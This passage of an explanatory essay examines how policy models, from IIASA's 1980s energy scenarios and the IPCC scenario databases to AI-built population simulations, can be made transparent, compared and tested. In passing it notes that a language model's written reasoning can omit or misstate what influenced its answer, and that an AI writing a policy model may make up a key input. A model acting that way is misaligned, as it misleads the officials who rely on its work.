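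The documentation also had gaps. In the input files for South and South-East Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa, Keepin found cost reductions for coal power that the published volumes did not mention. These reductions apparently explained why breeders grew at the maximum rate there. A widely published diagram showed three models linked in a loop, with the results of each used to correct the others, but one of the links existed only in theory. The later reports also did not cite tests that IIASA researchers had run in the 1970s, in which a technology's share of the energy supply ranged from nothing to over 70 per cent as costs changed.

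### The modellers rerun the model

Keepin and Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, took their criticism to the journal *Nature* in 1984. Häfele, who led the energy study, and his colleague Rogner had already replied that August in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? – A Rebuttal* (1984). They reran MESSAGE with Keepin's changes, which Keepin had not done.

Keepin had calculated that nuclear power would disappear from North America in the low-growth scenario by 2030 if it cost 16 per cent more and the limit on coal mining were 7 per cent higher. Häfele and Rogner reran the scenario with these changes, which took about five minutes. Nuclear output in 2030 was still 160 gigawatts, down from 491. They also found that Keepin's 7 per cent referred to coal over the whole fifty years, and that his calculation needed almost 40 per cent more coal in 2030 than the original limit allowed.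 When they allowed that much coal, 17 gigawatts of nuclear power remained.

They were right on both points, and showing it required someone who could run the model. But nuclear power fell by two-thirds after such modest changes, which supports Keepin's broader claim that the results were fragile.

Häfele and Rogner argued that Keepin had misunderstood what the model was for. They said they had used it to keep a huge number of figures consistent, and that the hard work lay in choosing the figures. Coal experts, for example, had to decide how much Western Europe could mine, separately from Australia and South Africa. Once experts have made those choices, they argued, the remaining calculation naturally looks trivial. This is a good defence of the study as organised expert judgement, but a weaker defence of Häfele's public description of its conclusions as "robust", because an official who heard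 that word would have expected the computer models to test the experts' judgement.

They also pointed out that the documentation had obviously been good enough for Keepin to evaluate the runs. That is true, but Keepin had an office at the institute, and one of his findings came from files that did not match the published volumes.

Wynne heard a different reply from defenders of the study, who said that everyone in the field already knew the results mirrored the inputs. He found that the study's publications gave the opposite impression. Keepin's results also surprised other energy experts. The argument lasted well beyond the study, and *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1992) still referred to its reverberations.

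### What IAM teams have opened since

IIASA now publishes MESSAGE as open-source software, with a guide for new users. Critics think the field still discloses too little. Robertson (2021) argues in *Transparency, trust, and integrated assessment models* that hidden value-laden assumptions have been a concern for about two decades. Robertson's main example is the public database of scenarios behind the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C. The database left out critical input data and the documents needed to interpret them. A reader could see how much carbon removal a scenario used without being able to find the costs that made removal attractive.

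Jim Skea and Priyadarshi Shukla, who led the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, responded to this and similar complaints in *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2021), written with two members of their support unit. They agree that the publication of input assumptions is patchy, and list what modellers and the IPCC had done about transparency by then.

| Level | What they opened | What was still missing or difficult |
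|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A shared wiki with full descriptions of 15 models, and a methods annex planned for the next report | Other models had only short "reference cards" |
| Input data | A request to teams for technology costs and energy needs, such as floor space | Many teams published no complete list of inputs |
| Code | Open code for GCAM, MESSAGE, REMIND and TIMES | Only some teams had done this |
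| Rerunning | Training material and standard inputs for the open models | Users needed scientific computing skills and a lot of time |
| Understanding | Online meetings with governments, companies and campaigners during the review of drafts | Users often lacked time to piece together papers, reports and websites from many years |

The database for the sixth report became public in April 2022, together with the report on cutting emissions. By then governments had approved the summary, so most outside researchers could use the full database to check the IPCC's conclusions but not to influence the text.

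Skea and colleagues note that IAM papers regularly pass peer review at leading journals. They say that the papers omit full lists of inputs partly because the lists would be unmanageably long, and that short-term project funding leaves modellers little time for documentation. These reasons are believable and involve no bad faith. But neither they nor peer review answers Robertson's complaint, because reviewers at even the best journals can't check inputs they never see.

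They also propose seven ways to judge whether transparency has improved. Most measure what people publish, such as papers on methods, open code and plain explanations for users. The most demanding is whether policymakers show that they understand the consequences of key modelling choices, and a modeller could publish everything else on the list without meeting it.

Some of what an outsider would want to know never gets into a model's documents. Beck (2017), in *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary*, interviewed IAM developers and watched them at work. Their choices depended on scientific theory and evidence, but also on limited resources, career considerations and inertia, and they recognised that some of these choices were partly value judgements. A wiki can record that a team uses a 5 per cent discount rate, but if the team kept that rate mainly because it had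 used it in its last three projects, the wiki probably won't include that reason.

### How the caveats get lost

Even when modellers state a limit clearly, it often fails to reach the people who use the scenario, because qualifications are easier to drop than results when a report is shortened. The IIASA study's 850-page technical volume, for example, stated that the limits fed into the model were "often quite tight". IIASA also distributed a 60-page summary, the researchers wrote magazine articles, and Häfele gave many speeches. Keepin found that the articles and speeches did not emphasise caveats that the technical volume contained.

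Specialists also write for each other. Wynne describes a professional language that mutes criticism, so that colleagues recognise a serious weakness where an outsider sees ordinary caution. Another modeller may infer from a phrase like "often quite tight" that the limits determined the answer, but a minister's adviser is unlikely to read it that way.

Databases add another difficulty because they distribute a scenario's numbers without the caveats, which stay in a paper. An insurer who uses flood estimates based on those numbers may not even know which scenario they came from. Wynne warns that hypotheses can come to be treated as certainties in this way, as each new study starts from the previous one and moves on to its own questions.

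A current example is temperature overshoot, which a whole-century carbon budget allows. Modellers understand it well, but Skea and colleagues concede that they could explain it better to people who use the results.

Beck recommends stating results conditionally. A modeller would write that the cheapest path includes a certain amount of carbon removal if removal costs $300 a tonne and the discount rate is 5 per cent, rather than that the world needs that amount. A journalist could still cut the conditions, but would have to do so deliberately. A finance ministry could also see which two figures to question.

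### Scores for AI developers

Anyone who builds a population simulation on a commercial language model depends on what the developer chooses to disclose about that model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, how it works and how people use it.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, as Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest result so far.

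Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. The drop therefore doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Comparisons with the first edition, from 2023, need the same caution. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the first edition covered ten companies and that the best scores ranged from 47 to 54.

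The gap between IBM and the average is more informative, since every company was scored on the same criteria. It suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. Stanford University (2025) concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. IAM teams had a stronger outside incentive, because they wanted their scenarios in IPCC reports and the IPCC could ask for more data when it invited submissions. A government that buys simulated surveys could similarly ask for more data in its contracts.

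A good score would still leave that government with questions. The index covers only the company that trains the language model, and a different company often writes the personas and prompts that turn the model into a simulated public. Newer models have also overtaken those assessed in the 2025 edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### Trained weights and readable code

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are often billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and change the questions. But the weights contain no readable setting like the discount factor in DICE, so an outsider can rerun the model freely and still understand very little about why it answers as it does. If a model is available only through its developer's servers,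 outsiders can't even rerun it once the developer withdraws it.

AI can also write a policy model as ordinary code. If an official asks for a model of a road charge, the AI might write a program with a line that makes one driver in five switch to the bus. A critic can find that line, change the figure to one in ten and rerun the program without using AI, just as a critic can change an assumption in DICE and rerun it.

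The code may not reveal where the "one in five" came from. The AI could have taken it from a good study of a similar city or made it up, which leaves the critic in much the same position as Keepin with IIASA's unexplained inputs. AI can also write code faster than officials can read it, so a program of 50,000 lines may go unread even if it is open to inspection. Another AI system could search it for the assumptions that matter most, but the ministry would then have to trust the search. A model's written reasoning can offer useful clues to how it reached an answer, but it is not a reliable record because it can omit or misstate what influenced the answer.

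Many systems will combine both kinds. In the stadium simulation, a critic who had the program could test the designers' 50 per cent setting in an afternoon. But to study how GPT-4.1 chooses exits, the critic would have to run many situations and look for patterns.

### Who could use what

In the climate cases, disclosing input data made the most difference, especially when outsiders could also test the effect of changing it. Keepin needed the input listings and printouts to show that the results repeated the assumptions. Hsiang's team used public data and code to find the error in Uzbekistan's figures, and Schötz used them to find that the damage study had overstated its certainty. In the acid-rain talks, governments could check their own countries' figures before accepting results from RAINS.

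Open code directly helped mostly specialists with time to spare and officials with a strong interest in a few of the numbers. It did much less for ministers and members of the public, who could not be expected to learn MESSAGE. Official reports on the US carbon price helped them more by stating the discount rate and whose harm counted, so a voter could object to either choice without running a model.

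For a simulated survey, the equivalent of the input data would be the personas, the exact prompts and the individual answers. An outside specialist would also need permission to change the personas and prompts and rerun the survey. For everyone else, the most useful disclosure would be a short list of the choices that affected the result most, with the result under each alternative.

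## What agreement between models shows

An official who can't check how a model works can still ask whether other models give the same answer. Climate modellers have organised such checks for more than thirty years through model intercomparisons, in which they run several models on the same question under common rules. When the models agree, the official still needs to know whether the agreement comes from an assumption they share.

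### How an intercomparison runs

The organisers of a model comparison choose a question, such as how much a climate target would cost without new nuclear power. They write a protocol that lists the runs each team must do, the inputs all teams share and the results to report. The teams run their own models and enter the results in a common template. The organisers then compare the results and lead the writing of the papers, as Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*. They release the data once the papers are published.

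Differences between models' results are easier to interpret when the models share inputs. If one team assumes 9 billion people in 2100 and another assumes 11 billion, a gap between their projected emissions is little evidence about the models themselves. If both assume 9 billion, the gap must come from something else, such as technology costs.

A diagnostic test narrows the search further. The organisers give every model the same simple change, such as a carbon price that starts at $50 a tonne and rises at a fixed rate, and record how far emissions fall. Suppose emissions fall by 60 per cent in one model and 25 per cent in another. The first model will usually need a lower carbon price to meet a strict target, and readers will know why before they see the main results.

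Teams in some projects also check their data for recent years against historical statistics and confirm that the parts add up to the totals. They look for changes that nobody could make in time, such as nuclear plants opening next year that no one has started to build. An odd result can reveal either a mistake in a model or an assumption that only one team made.

The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University published its first study in 1977 and coordinated most global IAM comparisons in the 1990s and 2000s. A comparison published in 1993 used ten models to study the cost of controlling carbon emissions. Another published in 2013 used 18 models to study how much the choice of available technologies mattered. The organisers invited teams they knew. The US government funded some of these teams, and others could join if they found their own money.

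ENGAGE, a more recent project funded by the European Union, published results from nine global models in 2021. Its teams compared carbon budgets for the whole century with budgets that rule out later net removals of carbon dioxide. Each model ran both kinds, so readers can see the effect of the budget rule within a single model without having to compare different teams' pathways. In EU projects, teams help design the protocol, but usually only those in the funded consortium can take part.

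Model intercomparison projects supplied about 70 per cent of the scenarios that Fujimori and colleagues counted in the IPCC's sixth report.

### A planned ensemble and an open call

An ensemble is a collection of model results that researchers assess together. The IPCC's physical science group draws on a planned ensemble. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, a standing body, sets the core experiments and approves the questions for any further comparison. Each climate model contributes a fixed type of simulation, which limits how far one team can dominate the ensemble.

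The IPCC group on cutting emissions instead issues an open call for scenarios. Any team may submit as many as it likes, on any question, as long as they contain the basic variables and fit the historical record. Critics cited by Gusheva and colleagues say that in practice the reporting template still favours IAMs.

The philosopher Francesco Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, traces the open call to a worry about neutrality. The IPCC is supposed to be relevant to policy without favouring a policy. At a workshop in 2005, participants warned that the IPCC would have a conflict of interest if it both created and assessed scenarios. It handed scenario-making to researchers the next year and later gave up control of the baselines too. The physical science group tries to be neutral by controlling the mix of models, while the mitigation group does so by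 not choosing whose scenarios count.

Nappo suggests judging an ensemble by who decides which scenarios and questions go into it ("ownership"), how assessors draw conclusions from it ("logic"), and whose decisions it helps ("purpose"). The mitigation group has given up most of its ownership. This protects it from accusations of favouritism, but the teams that submit scenarios still determine the mix. Those with long-term funding and fast software can submit hundreds, so they influence the totals more than a small team with a different approach.

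The open call is also more useful to some users than to others. Negotiators can learn a lot from it about how fast global emissions must fall, but a government can learn much less about how to plan for a world of regional conflict or how a global pathway would affect its own farmers. Nappo gives the example of Brazil, where biofuels support a chain of jobs from sugarcane fields to distilleries. Global models tend to omit this chain and produce roughly the same energy mix for Brazil as for other countries, while a Brazilian model can miss savings that depend on what other countries do.

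Planning a model comparison doesn't make its average safe to rely on either. Climate models also share parts and history. When the IPCC published its physical science report in 2021, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt urged colleagues to stop talking about the multi-model mean (*#NotAllModels*, 2021).

### What the sixth assessment's scenarios can support

For its sixth report, the mitigation group received 2,266 global scenarios during a 22-month call, according to Kikstra (2022). Nearly 1,700 passed the basic checks, and 1,202 also met the criteria for the climate assessment. IIASA's *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Scenarios Database*, which also includes national and sectoral studies, lists 3,131 scenarios from 188 modelling frameworks.

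The accepted global scenarios came from about two dozen IAMs, by Nappo's count. CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, counts more than 50, probably because it counts each version of a model separately. By CICERO's figures, four IAMs supplied two-thirds of the scenarios, and one study about half.

Around 90 per cent of the scenarios used the middle storyline, SSP2, so most assume a world population of slightly over 9 billion in 2100. The United Nations' central projection for that year, made in 2019, was nearly 11 billion. The range of populations in the database is narrow because most teams started from the same storyline, so it does not show that experts are confident about the figure.

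The median of such a collection depends on how many scenarios each team submits, so it isn't a probability or even a fair summary of what modellers think. Suppose one team submits 60 scenarios that reach net zero in 2050, and nine teams submit five each that reach it in 2070. The median date is 2050. If every team had submitted one scenario, the median would be 2070, even though the models were the same.

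Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, found that the model that contributed the most scenarios to the sixth report considerably influenced several of its headline figures for 1.5 °C, including the emission cuts needed by 2030 and the decline in fossil fuels. That model and the largest study also influenced the date for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions.

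Even if every team contributed the same number of scenarios, the median would not show which outcome is likely, because scenarios aren't random draws from possible futures. Modellers pick a target and look for a way to meet it. If they run more 1.5 °C pathways because interest in that target has grown, the share of such pathways in the database rises without making the world more likely to follow one.

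When a model finds no way to meet a target, there is usually no pathway to submit, which distorts the database further. Suppose ten models put the cost of staying below 2 °C at 1 to 5 per cent of income, with a median of 3 per cent, and only the four most optimistic can also reach 1.5 °C, at a median cost of 2.5 per cent. The database would then make the stricter limit look cheaper, although it costs more in every model that reached both. Nappo notes that the most ambitious pathways rest on more optimistic assumptions on average, and that the absence of failed runs probably helps explain why so few scenarios use the storylines in which cutting emissions is hardest. The IPCC partly corrected for this by scoring how unprecedented each pathway's changes would be, and publishing the failed attempts would also help.

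Some conclusions hold despite these problems. The sixth report found that emissions peaked before 2025 at the latest in pathways with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The evidence is that no team submitted a pathway to 1.5 °C with a later peak, though many had tried delayed action. Duplicates can't distort this finding as they distort a median, because a hundred copies of an early-peaking pathway would not hide one that peaked in 2030. The dominance of SSP2 does little harm, since a world where cutting emissions is harder would be unlikely to allow a later peak. But the finding depends on how hard teams looked for later-peaking pathways and on limits their models share, such as how fast clean power can grow. Many of the models also calculate results only at five- or ten-year intervals, so the date is less exact than it sounds.

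All the pathways that meet strict targets cut fossil fuel use deeply, but they differ widely in what replaces it. Some rely on renewables, others on changes in behaviour or on energy crops with carbon storage. The IPCC could therefore conclude that governments have a real choice in how to meet the targets.

Two well-matched runs are sometimes more informative than the whole database. The IPCC compared two 1.5 °C pathways from the same IAM, one set in a cooperative, sustainable world and the other in the middle storyline. The first was much cheaper, and since the model was the same, the comparison suggests that the saving came from the assumed world. *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled*, by Dekker and colleagues (2023), tries to separate such effects across the whole database by estimating how much of the spread comes from the climate target, the model and the storyline. This works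 best when every model has run every combination of target and storyline, which an open call can't guarantee.

### Twenty models can count as two

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of estimates is worth when the estimates tend to be wrong together. Suppose n models are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. (This ρ has nothing to do with the one in discounting.) The variance of their average, a measure of its uncertainty, is:

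variance of one model × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For m fully independent models, it would be the variance of one model divided by m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be as informative as the group:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent models (20 ÷ 10.5). Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

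| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The same arithmetic lay behind Schötz's criticism of the retracted damage study.

Nobody can calculate ρ for projections of 2100, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answers, but there are good reasons to think it is well above zero. Many IAMs share an economic core, take their population figures from the same storylines and use similar data. Modellers also adjust uncertain settings partly by looking at other models. Fujimori and colleagues rightly count learning from more advanced models as a benefit of intercomparison, but a team that moves an unusual result closer to the others without finding an error in it makes the agreement look stronger without adding evidence.

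### Language models that make the same mistakes

For language models, researchers can measure shared errors directly, because thousands of test questions have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. It counts only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the smaller set, where each question had three wrong options, the two models picked the same one 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among those options at random. In the larger set, they picked the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

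Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying a second model from another leading company may therefore add less independence than the different brand suggests.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank applicants for similar jobs, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. A good ranking should produce some exclusion, since weak applicants should do badly at most firms. But if the models make the same mistake about someone, applying elsewhere won't help that person much.

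Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula the three count as about 1.4 independent judges.

Adding weaker models can increase independence without improving the answer. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller open-weight models raised that to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) likewise found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on a test of Colombian law,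 below the best single model's 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the votes which model was right.

Numerical estimates are closer to what a policy model produces. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to estimation questions from 15 open-weight models. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. Thirty answers from different models counted as about 1.65 independent ones. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93 per cent, but their shared error barely changed. An official watching the debate might have mistaken this near-unanimity for progress. The models were fairly small, so the exact figures may not apply to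 the best ones, but the result strengthens the doubts about simulated expert panels.

Policy-makers also use models to find options, where the concern is that different models will suggest the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

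Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will score as similar on this scale. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains to be explained, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. In the 2026 paper's test with 15 models, about 80 per cent of the metaphors compared time to a river. Others compared it to pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and changing the prompt produced more variety. This suggests that a ministry looking for ways to cut traffic could benefit from asking for unusual options as well as asking more models.

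None of these experiments tested population simulations, whose errors may be more or less alike than those in the experiments. Researchers could find out by running several simulations of the same survey, comparing each with the real answers, and checking how similar their errors are.

### What the proposed reforms would require of AI

The mildest reform keeps the open call but changes how much each scenario counts. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) weights scenarios by their relevance to the question, their quality and how much they add to the others. Applying these weights to the sixth report's database reduced the influence of the largest models and studies and changed the dates for net zero. The IPCC had already made such choices case by case, for example by leaving 13 nearly identical scenarios out of the emission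 statistics in its 1.5 °C report. Sognnaes and Peters warn that weighting by model or study is not a simple solution. If every model counted equally, for instance, a model with a single odd run would have as much influence as one with hundreds of careful runs.

To weight AI-built models this way, assessors would have to know which language model each one runs on. If eight of ten companies selling simulated populations use the same language model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each used a different one. Companies often treat their choice of language model as a trade secret.

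A structured ensemble would go further and plan the collection in advance. Glen Peters and colleagues propose in *AR6 scenarios database* (2023) that peer-reviewed intercomparisons form its core, organised around gaps that matter to policy, with individual studies added. Planners could then make sure that the harder storylines get enough runs. Nappo mainly worries that a central body choosing the questions would be accused of bias, which the open call was meant to avoid. The risk is real, but critics would at least know who chose the questions.

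A structured comparison of population simulations could give every team the same question about a road charge and the same census totals. The organisers would hold back the results of a real survey as a diagnostic test, cap the number of entries per language model and include simple statistical methods that use no language model. The cap would matter more than it does for IAMs, because a team can produce thousands of AI runs overnight. A transport ministry that wanted the charge would be a poor organiser, since it could pick the questions most likely to show support.

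A living database would let anyone examine submissions while the collection is still growing, so outsiders could find errors and gaps before the IPCC reached its conclusions. Parts of this are under way for the seventh report. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites teams to submit to an open community database that IPCC authors can use. According to the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7*, the database won't exclude scenarios, but some may be flagged as unfit for parts of the assessment, and IPCC authors will decide how to judge fitness.

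Agreement between teams carries some weight when they submit without seeing each other's results. Nappo points out that if results are open during collection, teams may adjust theirs to match the others or add scenarios to support a conclusion they like. The problem would be worse for AI-built models, because published answers can end up in the training data of later language models, which may repeat them. Teams could deposit sealed results and open them all on the same day. This would keep the first round blind and still let outsiders check it, but later rounds would need new questions.

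Fujimori and colleagues propose an open platform for model intercomparisons. Anyone could propose a comparison to a coordinating body, possibly the IAMC, which would endorse the useful ones. The organisers would publish the protocol for comment before the runs began, and any team with a suitable IAM could join. Fujimori and colleagues hope this would bring in more teams from poorer countries, but warn that it would take more staff time and need money from many governments, including support for new teams. A comparison of national scenarios already uses an open call. The IAMC (2026) reports that the comparison's first study included data from 57 models from more than 30 countries, and that 96 teams have registered.

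Public comment on the protocol would suit AI-built models, because people who would pay a road charge could object to the wording of a question before anyone simulated their answers. Wider participation would help less if all the new teams used the same few language models. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, fifty models would count as fewer than two independent ones. An open platform for AI would therefore also have to fund sources of variety that the market may not supply, such as new interviews in countries with little data, language models trained on different texts, and policy models that don't use a language model.

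## How far models can be tested against events

Researchers can measure how often language models share mistakes because the test questions have known answers, but a projection for 2100 can't yet be compared with what happened. Suppose a modeller projects that a carbon tax introduced in 2027 would cut emissions in 2100 by 40 per cent compared with having no tax. Checking that figure would require waiting until 2100 and also observing a world without the tax, which is impossible. If a government repeals the tax in 2035, the projection no longer applies. If the tax stays and emissions barely fall, the modeller can say that population or economic growth differed from the inputs.

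When a projection turns out wrong, modellers may be right to blame its assumptions. A projection describes what would happen if the policy and many other assumptions held, so a wrong outcome shows only that at least one of them was wrong. Modellers can narrow down the cause by rerunning the model with the population, incomes and fuel prices that actually occurred. The inputs caused the error if it disappears in the rerun, and the equations are probably at fault if it remains.

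### Running IAMs over the past

*Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change Mitigation* (Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues, 2017) reviews eight ways to evaluate these models. Several, such as model comparisons, sensitivity tests and documentation, need no observations. The table shows four ways to use past events.

| Test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model over past years | Energy use in US buildings, 1995–2010 | The future may not work like the past |
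| Compare old projections with later events | IPCC emission scenarios from the late 1990s | Short-term swings hide long-term trends |
| Look for long-run patterns | Energy use rises as economies grow | No standard test for a good match |
| Test a simplified model of one sector | World farming, 1961–2006 | Simplifying can remove important causes |

The farming model reproduced the main trends in cropland, harvests and prices. Wilson and colleagues describe runs over past years in which modellers found mismatches with the historical record and changed their assumptions to reduce them. This is a good way to repair a model, but the better fit is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the modellers had already seen the data.

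Two errors can also cancel out. A model that overestimates car travel by 10 per cent and underestimates fuel use per kilometre by 9 per cent will get petrol sales almost exactly right, but it could still misjudge a policy that affects only travel or only fuel use per kilometre. A mismatch with history doesn't refute a model that calculates least-cost pathways, because governments may never have tried to follow the cheapest path.

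Wilson and colleagues, several of whom build IAMs, conclude that evaluation can't turn these models into reliable predictors. They ask instead whether a model is good enough for its purpose, and judge that partly by whether policymakers find it credible and useful. This standard is sensible for a tool that explores options, but policymakers can find a model credible and useful even when it is wrong. Wilson and colleagues also note that the IPCC's reports on climate science have long included a chapter on how well climate models perform, while its reports on cutting emissions have had no equivalent for IAMs.

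### The solar power projections

IAMs failed most clearly in projecting the cost of solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 IAM projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of about 23 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent at the actual rate.

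Models also projected too little solar construction, as Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues showed in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017). The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and more than 700 in 2020. Creutzig and colleagues attribute the growth largely to government support and to manufacturers quickly learning to make panels more cheaply. Some models also set a minimum cost for solar power or limited how fast it could spread.

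These assumptions reinforce each other. Suppose the cost of solar power falls by 20 per cent each time total production doubles. If a growth limit lets production rise only fourfold in a decade, costs fall by 36 per cent. If production rises eighteenfold, they fall by about 60 per cent. The limit therefore keeps solar power expensive in the model, which makes further growth look unattractive.

Modellers can reply that a scenario is not a forecast and that few people expected so much government support. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, largely agree. They don't claim that anyone could have foreseen the growth of solar power, and object mainly to the authority people gave the projections. The modellers' reply works for any single projection, but less well for a collection of 2,905 in which even the fastest projected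 fall in solar costs was less than half the real one. Modellers who explore "what if?" questions should have run some cases in which solar power became cheap quickly.

Modellers have since updated their costs. Luderer, Madeddu and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of declining renewable energy costs on electrification in low-emission scenarios*, found that electricity could supply 66 per cent of the energy people use by mid-century in a 1.5 °C scenario with limited bioenergy and carbon removal. That is about three times the current share and well above the share in earlier IPCC scenarios. Way and colleagues used a cost-forecasting method that researchers had tested on past data for more than 50 technologies, so at least the cost forecasts in a model can have a track record.

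Elder and colleagues want modellers to publish explanations instead of projections. For example, a modeller would say that a policy which reduces investors' risk lowers their interest rates and so makes wind power cheaper. Economists could check that claim without waiting decades or using the model. People's reactions to the claim would also be less likely to distort the test, whereas a pessimistic projection can discourage investment and so help make itself come true.

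### Simulated answers and real ones

Population simulations are easier to test than projections for 2100. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered survey questions, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks and gave the same survey answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

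According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the first version of the study reported that the simulated people were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. That figure is a ratio, not the share of answers that were right. A revised version, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, allows a fuller comparison.

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer | As a share of 79.5% |
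|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from age, sex, party and similar traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The interviews clearly help, but always giving the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, scores 75 per cent on the ratio. A ministry given a figure of "85 per cent accuracy" should ask what the simplest method would have scored. In the economic games, no simulation based on background information alone predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

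Simulations beat simple statistical models on some questions. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), about 4.5 per cent of simulated answers would have to change to match the real spread of opinion, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model based on demographic traits. The questions were new, but they came from survey series that the developers had used in training.

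In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) tested behaviour instead of opinions. They used ten simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates to predict how people moved around on ten dates during the Covid-19 pandemic, from October 2021 onwards. A formula fitted to earlier data converted the simulated choices into changes in visits to places such as shops and parks.

The simulation's average error was 20.7 per cent lower than a standard statistical model's, but the gain came entirely from workplaces, where the statistical model did extremely badly. The simulation did worse on groceries, public transport and time at home, three of the six categories. Without workplaces, its average error would have been about 18 per cent higher than the statistical model's.

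### When the model already knows the answer

Koaik and colleagues fitted their formula without using data from the test dates. But the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, came out more than three years after the test period began, so its training text probably included accounts of how people behaved in the pandemic. Koaik and colleagues also put the date in each prompt, so the model could have recalled part of what happened instead of working it out from the policy. They acknowledge that the model's later knowledge may distort results. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) had warned that simulated people might replay real events from the training data.

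In *S²-MAS* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong measured how much knowledge of later events can change models' choices. They simulated the finances of Chinese households after a 2018 tax cut. When they added statistics on what later happened to spending, one model changed 57 of 128 consumption choices and a larger one changed 38. They also could not establish that the test households were absent from all the data used to develop the models.

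The safest test uses events that happen after the language model's training ends. This test doesn't help with rare events, since an official who wants to simulate the next pandemic can't wait for it before checking the model.

### Predicting the effect of a policy

Even a genuine match with current opinion or behaviour doesn't show that a simulation can predict the effect of a new policy. Suppose 60 per cent of a city's commuters drive, and two simulations reproduce that figure. If one projects that a road charge would cut the share to 45 per cent and the other projects a cut to 58, their match with the current share doesn't show which projection is more accurate.

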